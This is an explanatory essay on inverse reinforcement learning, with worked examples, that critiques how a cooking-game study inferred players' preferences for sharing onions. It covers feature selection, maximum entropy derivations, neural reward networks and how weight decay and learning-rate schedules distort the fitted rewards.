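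The weights could be 1 and 0, for a player who likes putting onions on the bridge; 0 and 1, for a player who likes the partner to have them; or 3 and −2, for a player who strongly likes putting onions on the bridge but dislikes the partner having them. All three fit perfectly. If the partner then stops collecting onions, only w₁ counts, and agents with these rewards would give away 27%, 12% and 73% of their onions, respectively.

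Many algorithms settle such ties by favouring small weights. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* penalises large weights and puts a hard limit on each one. A penalty on the squares of the weights would give 0.5 and 0.5 here. The answer is stable, but the even split comes from the penalty and not from anything the players did.

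Real recordings can break the tie, because partners sometimes ignore a gift or fetch their own onions. The Washington traces are unusual because they all stop before the partner can pick up the gift, so whenever "other agent has onion" is on, the partner must have fetched the onion from its own store or collected an earlier gift. This makes it even harder to interpret the 0.27 and the 0.08 as the value players put on their gift reaching the partner.

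In one fixed kitchen, the six numbers that give the chef's position relative to the store, the bridge and the stove contain only two numbers' worth of information, because they are the same two coordinates with different constants subtracted. A network fitted to data from that kitchen can't distinguish "next to the bridge" from, for example, "three squares to the right of the store". Oliveira and colleagues later tested the reward in kitchens where they had moved the store, among other changes, so the two descriptions referred to different squares. Recording people in two or more layouts from the start would have helped to separate them.

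### Choosing features by looking at the results

The paper says that the features were "chosen and fine-tuned based on heuristics and training results". It gives a sensible reason for the heuristics, which is that the inputs contain information a chef needs to do the task, but the tuning is more concerning.

If a set of features carried no information about sharing, the fitted rewards would still rank the Latino group above the White group half of the time by chance. A researcher who tried three independent sets of this kind would have an 88% chance of finding the predicted order at least once. Nothing suggests that Oliveira and colleagues searched for that order, and "training results" may refer only to how closely the agents imitated the players. Choosing features on that basis would be a milder problem, but it would still weaken the test of imitation. The team judged each reward by comparing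 the trained agent's movements with the human behaviour in the training data. If they also used that comparison to choose the features, a good match would partly reflect that choice.

The usual remedy is to tune the features on some of the players, freeze them, and then fit and test the reward on the rest. The study had enough participants (300) to do this. In the study's favour, however, the 2023 version by Oliveira and colleagues lists the same 18 inputs, so the researchers can't have tuned them to the donation task they added for the 2025 paper.

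### Selecting features automatically

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose features with a statistical test instead of the researcher's judgement. The candidates are all the state variables, their squares and the product of every pair. The squares let a weighted sum favour a particular place. A sum containing only the chef's column, x, can make the reward rise or fall from left to right but can't make it peak at a bridge in column 4. Adding x² makes this possible, because −(x − 4)² = −x² + 8x − 16 is highest when x = 4.

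For d state variables, this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates. The 18 kitchen inputs would produce 189, including some duplicates, because squaring a yes/no feature doesn't change it. To reduce the number, Baimukashev and colleagues use the assumption in maximum entropy IRL that the logarithm of a trajectory's probability rises linearly with its reward. They estimate each recorded trajectory's probability from how common its states are in the data, score each candidate by how well it predicts that estimate, and keep the best. They then fit the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

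They tested this on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height (Acrobot). The demonstrations came from programs trained on a known reward, so the researchers could score the new agents on that same reward. Higher scores are better:

| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
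| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Hand-picked features worked on only one of the three problems, even though the researchers had refined them through trial and error. Using every candidate feature failed on CartPole, possibly because some features happened to correlate with the reward. The researchers who picked the features also invented the competing method, so this may not be the best that hand-picking can do. Still, the result shows that a knowledgeable person can easily choose badly, even on a problem with only a few state variables.

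The method needs a simulator and many consistent demonstrations. Baimukashev and colleagues used 100 or 200 trajectories per problem, all from an expert with a single goal, whereas the cooking-game traces come from 300 people who may have had different goals. The method also builds its features from products of state variables, so it can't select a feature for calls for help if the state doesn't record them.

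### Teaching features one at a time

A person can also teach the features directly. In Bobu and colleagues' method, someone who wants a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop first teaches it what "near the laptop" means. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it steadily away until the feature no longer applies. The researchers call this recorded movement a feature trace.

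The person never has to put a number on anything. The method only assumes that the feature gets weaker along the trace, so each earlier state should score higher than each later one. A trace of 31 states, which is about the average length in these experiments, gives 465 such comparisons. A neural network φ learns to predict them using the formula

P(s scores higher than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

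and a further term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the person has taught every feature, a few ordinary demonstrations are enough to fit the weights.

An expert could teach simple features, such as distance from the table, with only about four traces. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, to teach a simulated arm three features with ten traces each. The novices' features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. The study also compared the resulting rewards with those from deep IRL, which learns from the raw state without separate features. When the robot was missing just one feature, rewards that used the novices' version were more accurate than deep IRL's, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations on a real arm. When novices had taught all the features, their rewards were not reliably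 more accurate, and the researchers suspect that errors in the features accumulated. The novices had to drag the simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating, so a real arm might have given better results.

The approach can also detect that a feature is missing. Models of human choice often include a rationality parameter, β, which sets how strongly a person favours the better option. If someone's corrections look inefficient under every reward that the current features allow, the estimate of β drops. The robot then asks the person to teach it a new feature, rather than treating them as careless. The same check might have been useful in the kitchen, where a player who shares only in the last ten seconds looks erratic if the reward function has no feature for time.

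Somebody still has to know what the feature is and be able to demonstrate it from strong to weak. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way. "How much the partner needs an onion" probably falls between comfort and the features that are easy to demonstrate. A player couldn't act it out with a robot arm but could rank snapshots of the kitchen by how much the partner needs an onion in each.

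### Asking a language model

Recent work uses language models to do some of what the researcher or teacher did. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) start with an incomplete set of features and fit a reward. They show GPT-4o the person's demonstration next to the path that scores highest under the fitted reward, and ask for one feature that would explain the difference. GPT-4o also writes code to compute that feature. IRL then refits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the two paths are close enough.

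In a simulated task where the laptop had moved since training, this method earned 0.93 of the possible reward, on a scale from the worst path to the best. Asking the model for all the features and weights at once (one-shot prompting) earned 0.61, and learning from the raw state earned 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random. One-shot prompting tended to produce many irrelevant features. For keeping a distance from a person, though, the repeated cycle did no better than one-shot prompting (both earned 0.53). The experiments also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a researcher studying real people couldn't do.

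*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) starts with too many inputs instead of too few. Along with the demonstration, the person gives an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when an irrelevant number changes. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instructions without marking any inputs.

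With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", nearly half of the marked inputs were irrelevant, and the model missed about 9% of the relevant ones. Because of these errors, Hwang and colleagues train the reward function to rely less on unmarked inputs but don't delete them. Deleting them worked well when the marks were correct but poorly when the marks came from the language model, because the reward function can't use a relevant input that has been deleted.

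In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the entire reward function as Python code. It drafts several programs from examples of expert and random behaviour, then revises the better ones using the cases they get wrong. On 20 tasks in a simulated maze, eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce code that scored every expert state above every other state. The results were weaker on a simulated humanoid, possibly because language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. Sapora and colleagues accept that neural networks are better suited to inputs such as camera images.

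Code is about as easy to read as a reward function can be. But most of those maze tasks have a definite end, such as reaching a red ball, and the researchers counted only the final state of each expert trajectory as a good example. Recognising that a task is complete is easier than inferring how much of one person's soup is worth giving up for another's. None of these three methods has yet been used to infer a trade-off between two people's results.

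Using a language model also brings in the model's priors about people. Peng and colleagues say that their method works only when those priors agree with the behaviour. That limitation is acceptable for a task like watering a plant, but in a study of whether two groups differ in generosity, a model with a prior that people care about fairness may propose fairness features, and their weights would be open to all the errors above.

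### Readable features and learned ones

Oliveira and colleagues would like future agents to learn their own features, because the study's features were built for one game and, as they note, hand-made features can introduce bias. They also point out that people may not be able to interpret learned features, which is a serious drawback for a study of sharing. If a network learned a feature that responds to some mixture of positions and onions, its weight might help an agent imitate people, but nobody could tell from it how much those people cared about their partner.

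A less obvious risk of readable features is that people trust the labels. A label helps people question a feature's weight but doesn't make the weight correct. The invented player above had a large weight on helping an empty-handed partner, which most readers would take as sympathy for people with nothing to carry. But the researcher chose that label, and the weight was large because the features left out the partner's calls for help.

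For the cooking game, the best option is probably still a short list of features chosen by hand, as long as the researchers settle on it before they see any fitted rewards and include the scores, the clock and the calls for help. They could then drop one feature at a time and refit to see which weights change. It would also be worth asking the players, after the last round, why they left an onion on the bridge. Their answers wouldn't be fully reliable, but they might well mention something that isn't among the 18 inputs.

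## Fitting the reward step by step

Once researchers have traces and features, they need a rule for choosing the reward function that best explains the traces. Matching the players' feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did, isn't enough to settle the choice. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that many different mixtures of behaviour have the same totals, and that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Their method, maximum entropy IRL, uses a reward function to assign a probability to every possible trajectory, and selects the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The Washington study used a neural-network version of this method.

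### From feature totals to probabilities

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If each trajectory τ has probability P(τ), the entropy is −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ). It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all trajectories are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature totals, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons that the totals don't support.

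Finding this distribution is a standard problem in constrained optimisation. Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals along a trajectory and f̃ the average list in the demonstrations. Attach a multiplier w to each total that has to match and another, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and then look for the maximum of

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + ν (Σ P(τ) − 1)

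At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero, so −ln P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + ν = 0. Rearranging gives

P(τ) = e^(w · f(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers have become the feature weights of a reward function, and w · f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, R(τ). Two routes with the same total reward are equally probable, while a route worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The model therefore allows people to take inferior routes, but less often the worse the route is.

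This formula assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that each action in a given state has exactly one possible result.

### Why the fit stops

The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is R(τ) − ln Z. Averaged over the demonstrations, this gives the log-likelihood L = w · f̃ − ln Z, which measures how well the weights explain the data. Changing a weight affects both terms. The derivative of ln Z is Σ P(τ) f(τ), the feature total that the model expects on average, so

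∂L/∂w = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient is the demonstrated feature total minus the expected one. If players leave onions on the bridge more often than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on "onion on bridge". That makes trajectories ending at the bridge more probable, which shrinks the difference. Once the two totals are equal, the gradient is zero and the weight stops changing. With deterministic dynamics and a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so small steps along the gradient will reach it.

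The same calculation works for the reward of a single state. The gradient with respect to that reward is the state's visitation count (how often it occurs on average) in the demonstrations minus its expected visitation count under the model.

Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected counts without listing every trajectory, which would be impractical because six possible actions over ten steps already make about 60 million sequences. They work backwards from the end, summing e^R over all the ways to continue from each state and action. These sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the starting state then uses these probabilities to calculate how often each state is expected to occur.

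### Giving or cooking, 2,958 times

We can illustrate the arithmetic by treating each of the 2,958 Washington traces as a single choice between giving the onion and cooking it, ignoring the route. The study's own model instead assigns a reward to every state along the way. Players gave away 476 onions, or 16.1%, and cooked 2,482. The odds of giving are again e^(r_give − r_cook), where r_give and r_cook are the rewards for giving and cooking.

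Start with both rewards at zero, so that the model predicts 50% giving. The gap between the observed and predicted shares is −0.339 for giving and +0.339 for cooking. Multiplying each gap by a step size of 2 and adding it to the corresponding reward gives the following sequence:

| Round | r_give − r_cook | Predicted share of giving | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | −33.9 points |
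| 1 | −1.36 | 20.5% | −4.4 points |
| 2 | −1.53 | 17.8% | −1.7 points |
| 3 | −1.60 | 16.8% | −0.7 points |
| Limit | −1.65 | 16.1% | 0 |

The limit is ln(476/2482), which is about −1.65. The two rewards end up at −0.83 and 0.83. If both had started at 5, they would have ended at 4.17 and 5.83, and the predictions would have been the same. The data determine only the difference between the rewards, so we can tell from this fit that cooking was worth more to players than giving onions away, but not whether they liked or disliked giving them away.

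Putting the routes back in changes even the difference in reward. If three equally good routes lead to the pot and only one leads to the bridge, a maximum entropy model with equal rewards for all four predicts 75% cooking without any preference for soup. To explain the same 16.1%, each route to the pot needs to be worth only 0.55 more than the route to the bridge. A fitted preference for cooking therefore depends partly on how many routes lead to the pot.

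### When actions have uncertain results

Transitions in a shared kitchen may be random, if only because the partner's next move is uncertain. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied e^R(τ) by the probability of each transition and assumed that the randomness had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can fail. An agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The formula treats the successful shortcut as a path the agent can choose, with ln 2 (about 0.69) subtracted from its reward. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the formula predicts that it will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected reward. The equivalent mistake in the kitchen would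 be to assume that a player who leaves an onion on the bridge also controls whether the partner takes it.

Ziebart's later correction replaces the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which includes only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what has happened so far. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), this removes a bonus for randomness in the environment, which could otherwise lead a policy to seek out unpredictable places. The corrected policy comes from three equations, which a program solves by working backwards from the end of the task:

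Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a), with the sum running over the actions

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action, and V is the value of being in a state. V is a "soft" maximum that also takes some account of the other actions, whereas ordinary planning would set V to the value of the best action alone. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, V is 1.31 and the policy chooses the better one 73% of the time. The gradient is still the demonstrated count minus the expected count.

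*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the corrected model is identical to the 2008 one when the dynamics are deterministic. The scripted bot in the Washington study was fairly predictable, so the correction probably makes little difference there. It matters more with less predictable partners. Researchers still build on the corrected model; *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, applies the causal version to games with very large numbers of players.

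### Replacing the weighted sum with a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to calculate the reward from the features. The network's parameters, θ, affect the likelihood only through the rewards of the states, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂r(s)/∂θ, with the sum running over states

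The first factor in the gradient is the state's visitation count in the demonstrations, μ_D(s), minus its expected count, E[μ(s)]. The second is how much each parameter affects that state's reward. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates this effect by working backwards from the output through each layer. The older weighted-sum method is the special case of a network with no hidden layer.

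Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on a grid of red and blue cells called Binaryworld. The reward of a cell depends on how many of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block around it are blue. It is positive for four, negative for five and zero otherwise. No weighted sum can express this, because turning one more cell blue raises the reward when three are already blue and lowers it when four are. Given 128 demonstrations, the network reproduced the pattern accurately, even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than a competing method to do equally well.

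Gleave and Toyer note that the network version loses the feature-matching justification because its reward is nonlinear, although the method seems to work well in practice. It still maximises the likelihood, but the likelihood may now have several peaks, and a fit can stop at any of them.

### The loop in the Washington study

Oliveira and colleagues used a small network with two layers. The first layer computes 200 intermediate numbers, called hidden units, each a different weighted sum of the 18 inputs. The network then applies an exponential linear unit (ELU) function to each hidden unit, which leaves a positive number x unchanged and replaces a negative one with e^x − 1. Without this function, the two layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The output layer combines the 200 results into one number, the reward of the state.

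The researchers trained four of these networks, for the Latino, White, altruistic and non-altruistic datasets. Each started with initial weights and went through the same cycle many times:

1. The network calculates a reward for each state from its features.
2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, which keeps training stable.
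3. The program uses the policy to estimate the expected visitation count of every state.
4. It subtracts these counts from the counts in the human traces.
5. Backpropagation passes the differences through the network, and the program adjusts the weights.

The inner loop trains the policy, and the outer loop adjusts the reward. Both have settings that can change the result, such as the learning rate and weight decay. The researchers tuned PPO's settings with an automatic search. The bot counts as part of the environment throughout. If several players were learning, the environment would keep changing during the fit, which *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* describes as a source of larger errors in the reward.

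Using PPO in the inner loop departs from the derivation. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated the soft policy with a version of the equations above. PPO can approximate that policy if its objective includes the right bonus for randomness, but Oliveira and colleagues don't report one. In the give-or-cook example, a policy that simply maximised reward would either cook every onion or give every onion away, depending on which was worth slightly more. Its share of giving would jump between 0 and 100% instead of settling at 16.1%, and the fitted difference would hover around zero instead of reaching −1.65. The actual distortion is probably milder, because policies trained with PPO usually keep some randomness.

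The visitation counts also have to be comparable. Oliveira and colleagues deleted every state in which a player stood still, but they don't report whether they did the same to the policy's trajectories. If they didn't, the agent's pauses would add visits with no counterpart in the human data, and the fit would lower the reward wherever the agent had paused.

Traces of different lengths can also cause a mismatch. Gleave and Toyer warn that many IRL programs assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. An agent that earns a positive reward at every step then does better by taking longer. At 0.2 per step, for example, a five-step walk to the pot earns 1.0 and a three-step walk to the bridge earns 0.6, regardless of any preference for soup. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes when comparing algorithms. The Washington paper doesn't say when its training episodes ended.

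### More parameters than traces

The first layer has 18 × 200 = 3,600 weights and the second has 200. If both layers also have biases, which are constants added to each weighted sum, these add 201 parameters, for a total of 4,001. That is more than the 2,958 traces in the whole study and over eight times the 476 traces in the altruistic dataset.

Neural networks commonly have more parameters than data points and can still work. Counting each trace as one data point also understates the data, since each trace contains several states. It is more useful to consider how many different inputs the network has to handle. If the left half of the kitchen has ten free squares, a chef carrying an onion can be on any of them, facing any of four directions, with three other yes/no inputs on or off, which makes at most 320 combinations. A network with 4,001 parameters can probably assign almost any reward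 to each combination separately, much like a lookup table. In a new kitchen, though, the rewards for unfamiliar combinations will depend heavily on the initial weights and training settings.

### Judging the fit

Wulfmeier and colleagues had invented the reward functions behind their demonstrations, so they could measure how much true reward a policy lost when it followed the fitted reward instead. Nobody knows the true reward of the Washington players, so Oliveira and colleagues compared behaviour. They calculated the mean squared error between the state trajectories of the trained policy and those of the humans, which is the average of the squared differences at each point.

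This measure can favour a policy that never shares over one that shares as often as the humans did. Suppose each policy's trajectories are paired at random with human ones, and the error is 1 between a giving trajectory and a cooking one and 0 between two of the same kind. A policy that always cooks has an average error of 0.16, because it is wrong only when the human gives. A policy that gives away 16.1% of its onions, as the humans did, has an average error of 0.27, because its gifts rarely coincide with theirs. Comparing average trajectories would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify how the researchers matched the trajectories.

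Timing can distort the error too. An agent that takes the human's route to the bridge but starts one step later may differ from the human at nearly every step, despite making the same choice. If the states contain coordinates as well as yes/no values, a position three squares off adds nine times as much squared error as a missing onion on the bridge.

The paper gives no figure for the error and doesn't mention setting any players aside for testing. Ziebart and colleagues had fitted their reward to a fifth of the usable taxi trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. For the cooking game, the most useful test would be a simpler one, checking whether the agent gives away onions as often as players left out of the fit do.

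### Reading a reward out of the network

In a weighted sum, a feature's weight is the amount it adds to the reward in every state, but in a network with hidden units that amount can depend on the other features. For example, a hidden unit might add "other agent has onion" to "onion on bridge", subtract 1 and apply the ELU. Giving the partner an onion then raises the unit's output by 0.63 (from −0.63 to 0) when the bridge is empty, and by 1 (from 0 to 1) when an onion is already on the bridge. A network with 200 units can have many such interactions.

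To report one value per feature, a researcher has to summarise the feature's effects across states. One option is to switch the feature on and off in a typical state and measure the difference. Another is to do this in every recorded state and average the results. If the bridge is empty 90% of the time, the average in this example is 0.67. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give different answers, and the average depends on which states people visited.

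Oliveira and colleagues report these values:

| Training data | Onions in pot | Onion on bridge | Other agent has onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic traces | 1 | No number given | 0 |
| White players | 1 | Lower than for Latino players | 0.08 |
| Latino players | 1 | Higher than for White players | 0.27 |
| Altruistic traces | 1 | No number given | 1 |

The paper shows the values for "onion on bridge" only as bars in a chart. It calls them "scaled" but doesn't explain how the researchers isolated each feature's contribution or scaled the values. Anyone trying to reproduce them would have to start with moral-ai-irl, the public repository that Oliveira and colleagues list for their code and data.

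The top and bottom rows should be read with some caution. In the altruistic dataset, no trace ends with the player putting the onion in their own pot, yet "onions in pot" has the maximum value of 1, the same as the partner having an onion. Separately trained networks are unlikely to produce such round numbers by themselves. The numbers may come from the scaling, or the researchers may have set them by hand as reference points for a later task in which an agent decides whether to donate money.

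The order of the two middle rows matches how much the groups shared. The sizes are harder to interpret, because the Latino value is more than three times the White value, while Latino players gave away about 1.7 times as many onions per soup. Without the scaling procedure, readers shouldn't conclude that one group cared three times as much about its partner. The paper also gives each value without a range, so readers can't tell how much it would change with a different sample of players or a second training run.

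### Two other ways to fit a reward

Bayesian IRL deals directly with that missing range. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and updates it using the demonstrations:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

The result is a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best fit. In the give-or-cook example, if no value is preferred at the start, the difference in value between giving and cooking would have a 95% probability of lying between about −1.75 and −1.55. This range treats all 2,958 traces as independent, but each player contributed about ten, so the true uncertainty is larger. The separate values of giving and cooking would remain as uncertain as the prior allowed, which reporting them only as −0.83 and 0.83 would not show.

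Early Bayesian IRL modelled choices one action at a time instead of comparing whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two split at a second. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the action-based model gives one half to the first route and one quarter to each of the others. On the taxi data, the maximum entropy model did slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance compared with 77.3%.

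The main drawback of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computation it needs. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as tasks with few states. One chef carrying one onion to one of two places is probably simple enough, at least if the reward is a weighted sum of features. A Bayesian fit would have suited the Washington data because it could show whether the gap between the two groups was larger than the uncertainty in each.

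Adversarial IRL is designed for larger problems. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given state and action came from a human or from the policy:

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function, usually a neural network, and D is the estimated probability that the example is human. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). The reward is therefore higher for actions that look human and for actions to which the policy gives a low probability. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The method needs neither a sum over all states nor the transition probabilities, and it has worked on simulated robots and some Atari games.

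If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two, so D is one half everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the human's action probabilities. For the onion choice, f would be ln 0.161 = −1.83 for giving and ln 0.839 = −0.18 for cooking, and the difference is again −1.65. Over longer tasks, f combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, so isolating the reward requires further assumptions, including deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer also caution that the theory doesn't prove that training converges. For a game as small as this one, adversarial training would add a second network to tune and still return a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

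## How optimisation settings change the fitted reward

Two researchers using the same traces, features and algorithm can still get different rewards if they choose different hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast the weights change and how long training lasts. To test how much these settings matter, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated robot tasks in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the demonstrator's average, an adversarial method tuned on a one-legged hopping robot scored 1.19 on that robot, but with the same settings it scored 0.12 on a four-legged robot and 0.08 at opening a door.

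Anyone watching the four-legged robot would notice the failure, but an error in a fitted reward can be harder to notice because nobody knows the correct reward values.

### Weight decay

Oliveira and colleagues trained their reward network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves the fit. They report a learning rate of 0.001, which scales the steps, and a weight decay of 0.9.

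Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, meant to stop a network from fitting accidents in the data. Instead of maximising the average log-likelihood L alone, training maximises

L − (k/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where k is the weight decay. The derivative of (k/2)w² is kw, so each update also pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The Washington paper's names for its settings match those in PyTorch, a widely used software library, where k is 0 unless the user changes it. A forum thread, *A bug of pytorch about optim.sgd(weight_decay)*, quotes the line of code that adds k times the weight to the gradient.

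The two weights in the give-or-cook example are r_give and r_cook. With a penalty, the fit stops when the remaining gap between the observed and predicted shares balances the pull towards zero:

0.161 − P(give) = k × r_give

0.839 − P(cook) = k × r_cook

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so r_cook = −r_give. Writing d for the difference r_give − r_cook, we get

P(give) = 0.161 − kd/2

Since d is negative, the model now predicts that the players give more than they actually did. At k = 0.9, the solution is d = −0.49, and the predicted share is 0.161 + 0.45 × 0.49, or about 38%. The players now appear to have only a mild preference for cooking, although their choices haven't changed.

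The penalty also shrinks differences between groups. Suppose one group gives away 20% of its onions and another 10%. Without a penalty, their fitted values of d are −1.39 and −2.20, a gap of 0.81. At k = 0.9, they are −0.43 and −0.58, a gap of 0.15. The groups stay in the same order, but the size of the gap mostly reflects the penalty.

In a neural network, the penalty applies to the weights, but the reward depends on products of weights from successive layers, so the reward shrinks by a different rule. For example, a small network might have one hidden unit, with input weights of −w for giving and w for cooking, and an output weight of v. The two rewards then differ by D = 2vw, and the penalty is (k/2)(v² + 2w²). The smallest penalty for a given D is kD/√2, which is proportional to D. When the rewards are equal, the model predicts 50% giving, while the players gave 16.1% of the time, so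 the first small increase in D improves the log-likelihood by 0.339 per unit. If k is above 0.48, k/√2 is more than 0.339, so any difference would add more to the penalty than to the log-likelihood, and the best fit is a reward of zero for everything.

| Weight decay k | d, rewards fitted directly | Predicted giving | d, two-layer network | Predicted giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.65 | 16% | −1.65 | 16% |
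| 0.001 | −1.65 | 16% | −1.65 | 16% |
| 0.1 | −1.25 | 22% | −1.20 | 23% |
| 0.9 | −0.49 | 38% | 0 | 50% |

Adding hidden units doesn't change the threshold, but larger inputs do. If the inputs were 5 instead of 1, the network could produce the same rewards with smaller weights, and at k = 0.9 it would settle at −0.90 and predict 29%. The Washington network receives positions in grid squares, which can be several units, and information about the partner as 0 or 1. Weight decay therefore penalises the network less for explaining sharing by where the chef stands than by what the partner holds. This could well have lowered the fitted values of the partner features, though probably for both groups.

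It is hard to tell how strong a decay of 0.9 was. The calculations above assume that the program averages over traces, as the published algorithm suggests. If the code summed over all 2,958 traces instead, the penalty would have the same effect as k = 0.0003 here, which is negligible. Each trace also contains several states, so the evidence in the real fit counteracts the penalty more than a single choice does. The small networks illustrate a possible effect of the setting, but they are not evidence that the Washington rewards collapsed, and the published feature values are clearly not all zero.

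Other researchers have used very different decay values. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), which learns from both good and undesirable demonstrations, used 0.001 with a different optimiser. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that a decay of 10 worked best, far above the usual values in supervised learning. They trained over 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 settings, so this is fairly strong evidence that a large decay can help a robot imitate. But they scored the agents on task performance. A heavily shrunken reward can still rank actions correctly, which may be all a robot needs. Comparing how much two groups of people value a partner's onion also requires the sizes of the rewards to be accurate.

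### A learning rate that runs out

Most training programs lower the learning rate as they go, so that the weights settle down. The Washington study used an exponential schedule with a factor of 0.999. If the schedule advances after every update, the first rate is 0.001, the next is 0.001 × 0.999, and so on. All the rates that training could ever apply then add up to

0.001 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …) = 0.001 / (1 − 0.999) = 1

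This total limits how far the fit can go, however long it runs. Apart from the decay, no weight can move further than the size of the largest gradient it receives.

It also determines how much of the random starting point survives. Before training, the program gives every weight a small random value. Consider a weight for which the data supply no gradient, so that only weight decay acts on it. An update at rate η multiplies this weight by 1 − 0.9η, which is very close to e^(−0.9η) when η is small. Multiplying the factors for all the updates adds up the rates in the exponent, so the surviving fraction is

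e^(−0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.41

About 41% of the starting weight remains after unlimited training. If a reward depends on two layers of such weights, roughly 17% of the initial reward remains (0.41 × 0.41).

If an input is always zero during training, its weights get no gradient from the data. For example, if no player in the recordings ever faced west with an onion, and neither did the policy during the fit, the 200 weights attached to "facing west" would keep 41% of their random initial values. This does no harm until somebody moves the stove to the west wall, when the agent's reward for turning towards it would depend partly on those values.

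A schedule like this can also stop the fit before it has matched the data. If we apply the same rates to the give-or-cook example, starting with both rewards at zero and leaving out weight decay, the difference only reaches −0.54 and the model predicts 37% giving. With a weight decay of 0.9, it predicts 41%. The prediction still depends on the starting rewards, even though every fit uses the same 2,958 choices. It ends at 47% if giving starts out worth 1 more than cooking, and at 35% if giving starts out worth 1 less.

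The real network can adjust its reward much faster than this because hundreds of weights contribute to every change, so it may have come far closer to the players' behaviour. But the weights stop moving and the training curve goes flat both when a fit has converged and when the learning rate has become too small to change it noticeably. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to compare the model's visitation counts with the players' counts. If the fit has converged, they should match, apart from any gap the penalty leaves.

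All of this depends on when the learning-rate schedule advances, which Oliveira and colleagues don't report. Their published algorithm makes one weight update per outer step, so advancing once per update is a natural reading. PyTorch's documentation describes *ExponentialLR* as decaying the rate every epoch, which usually means one pass through the training data, but the timing depends on the user's code. If the code made ten updates for each advance, the rates would add up to 10 and only about 0.01% of a starting weight would remain. The paper also doesn't report the number of outer steps, which appears in the algorithm only as N. If training stopped after 100 updates, 92% of the starting weight would remain. The study's public code may show which case applies.

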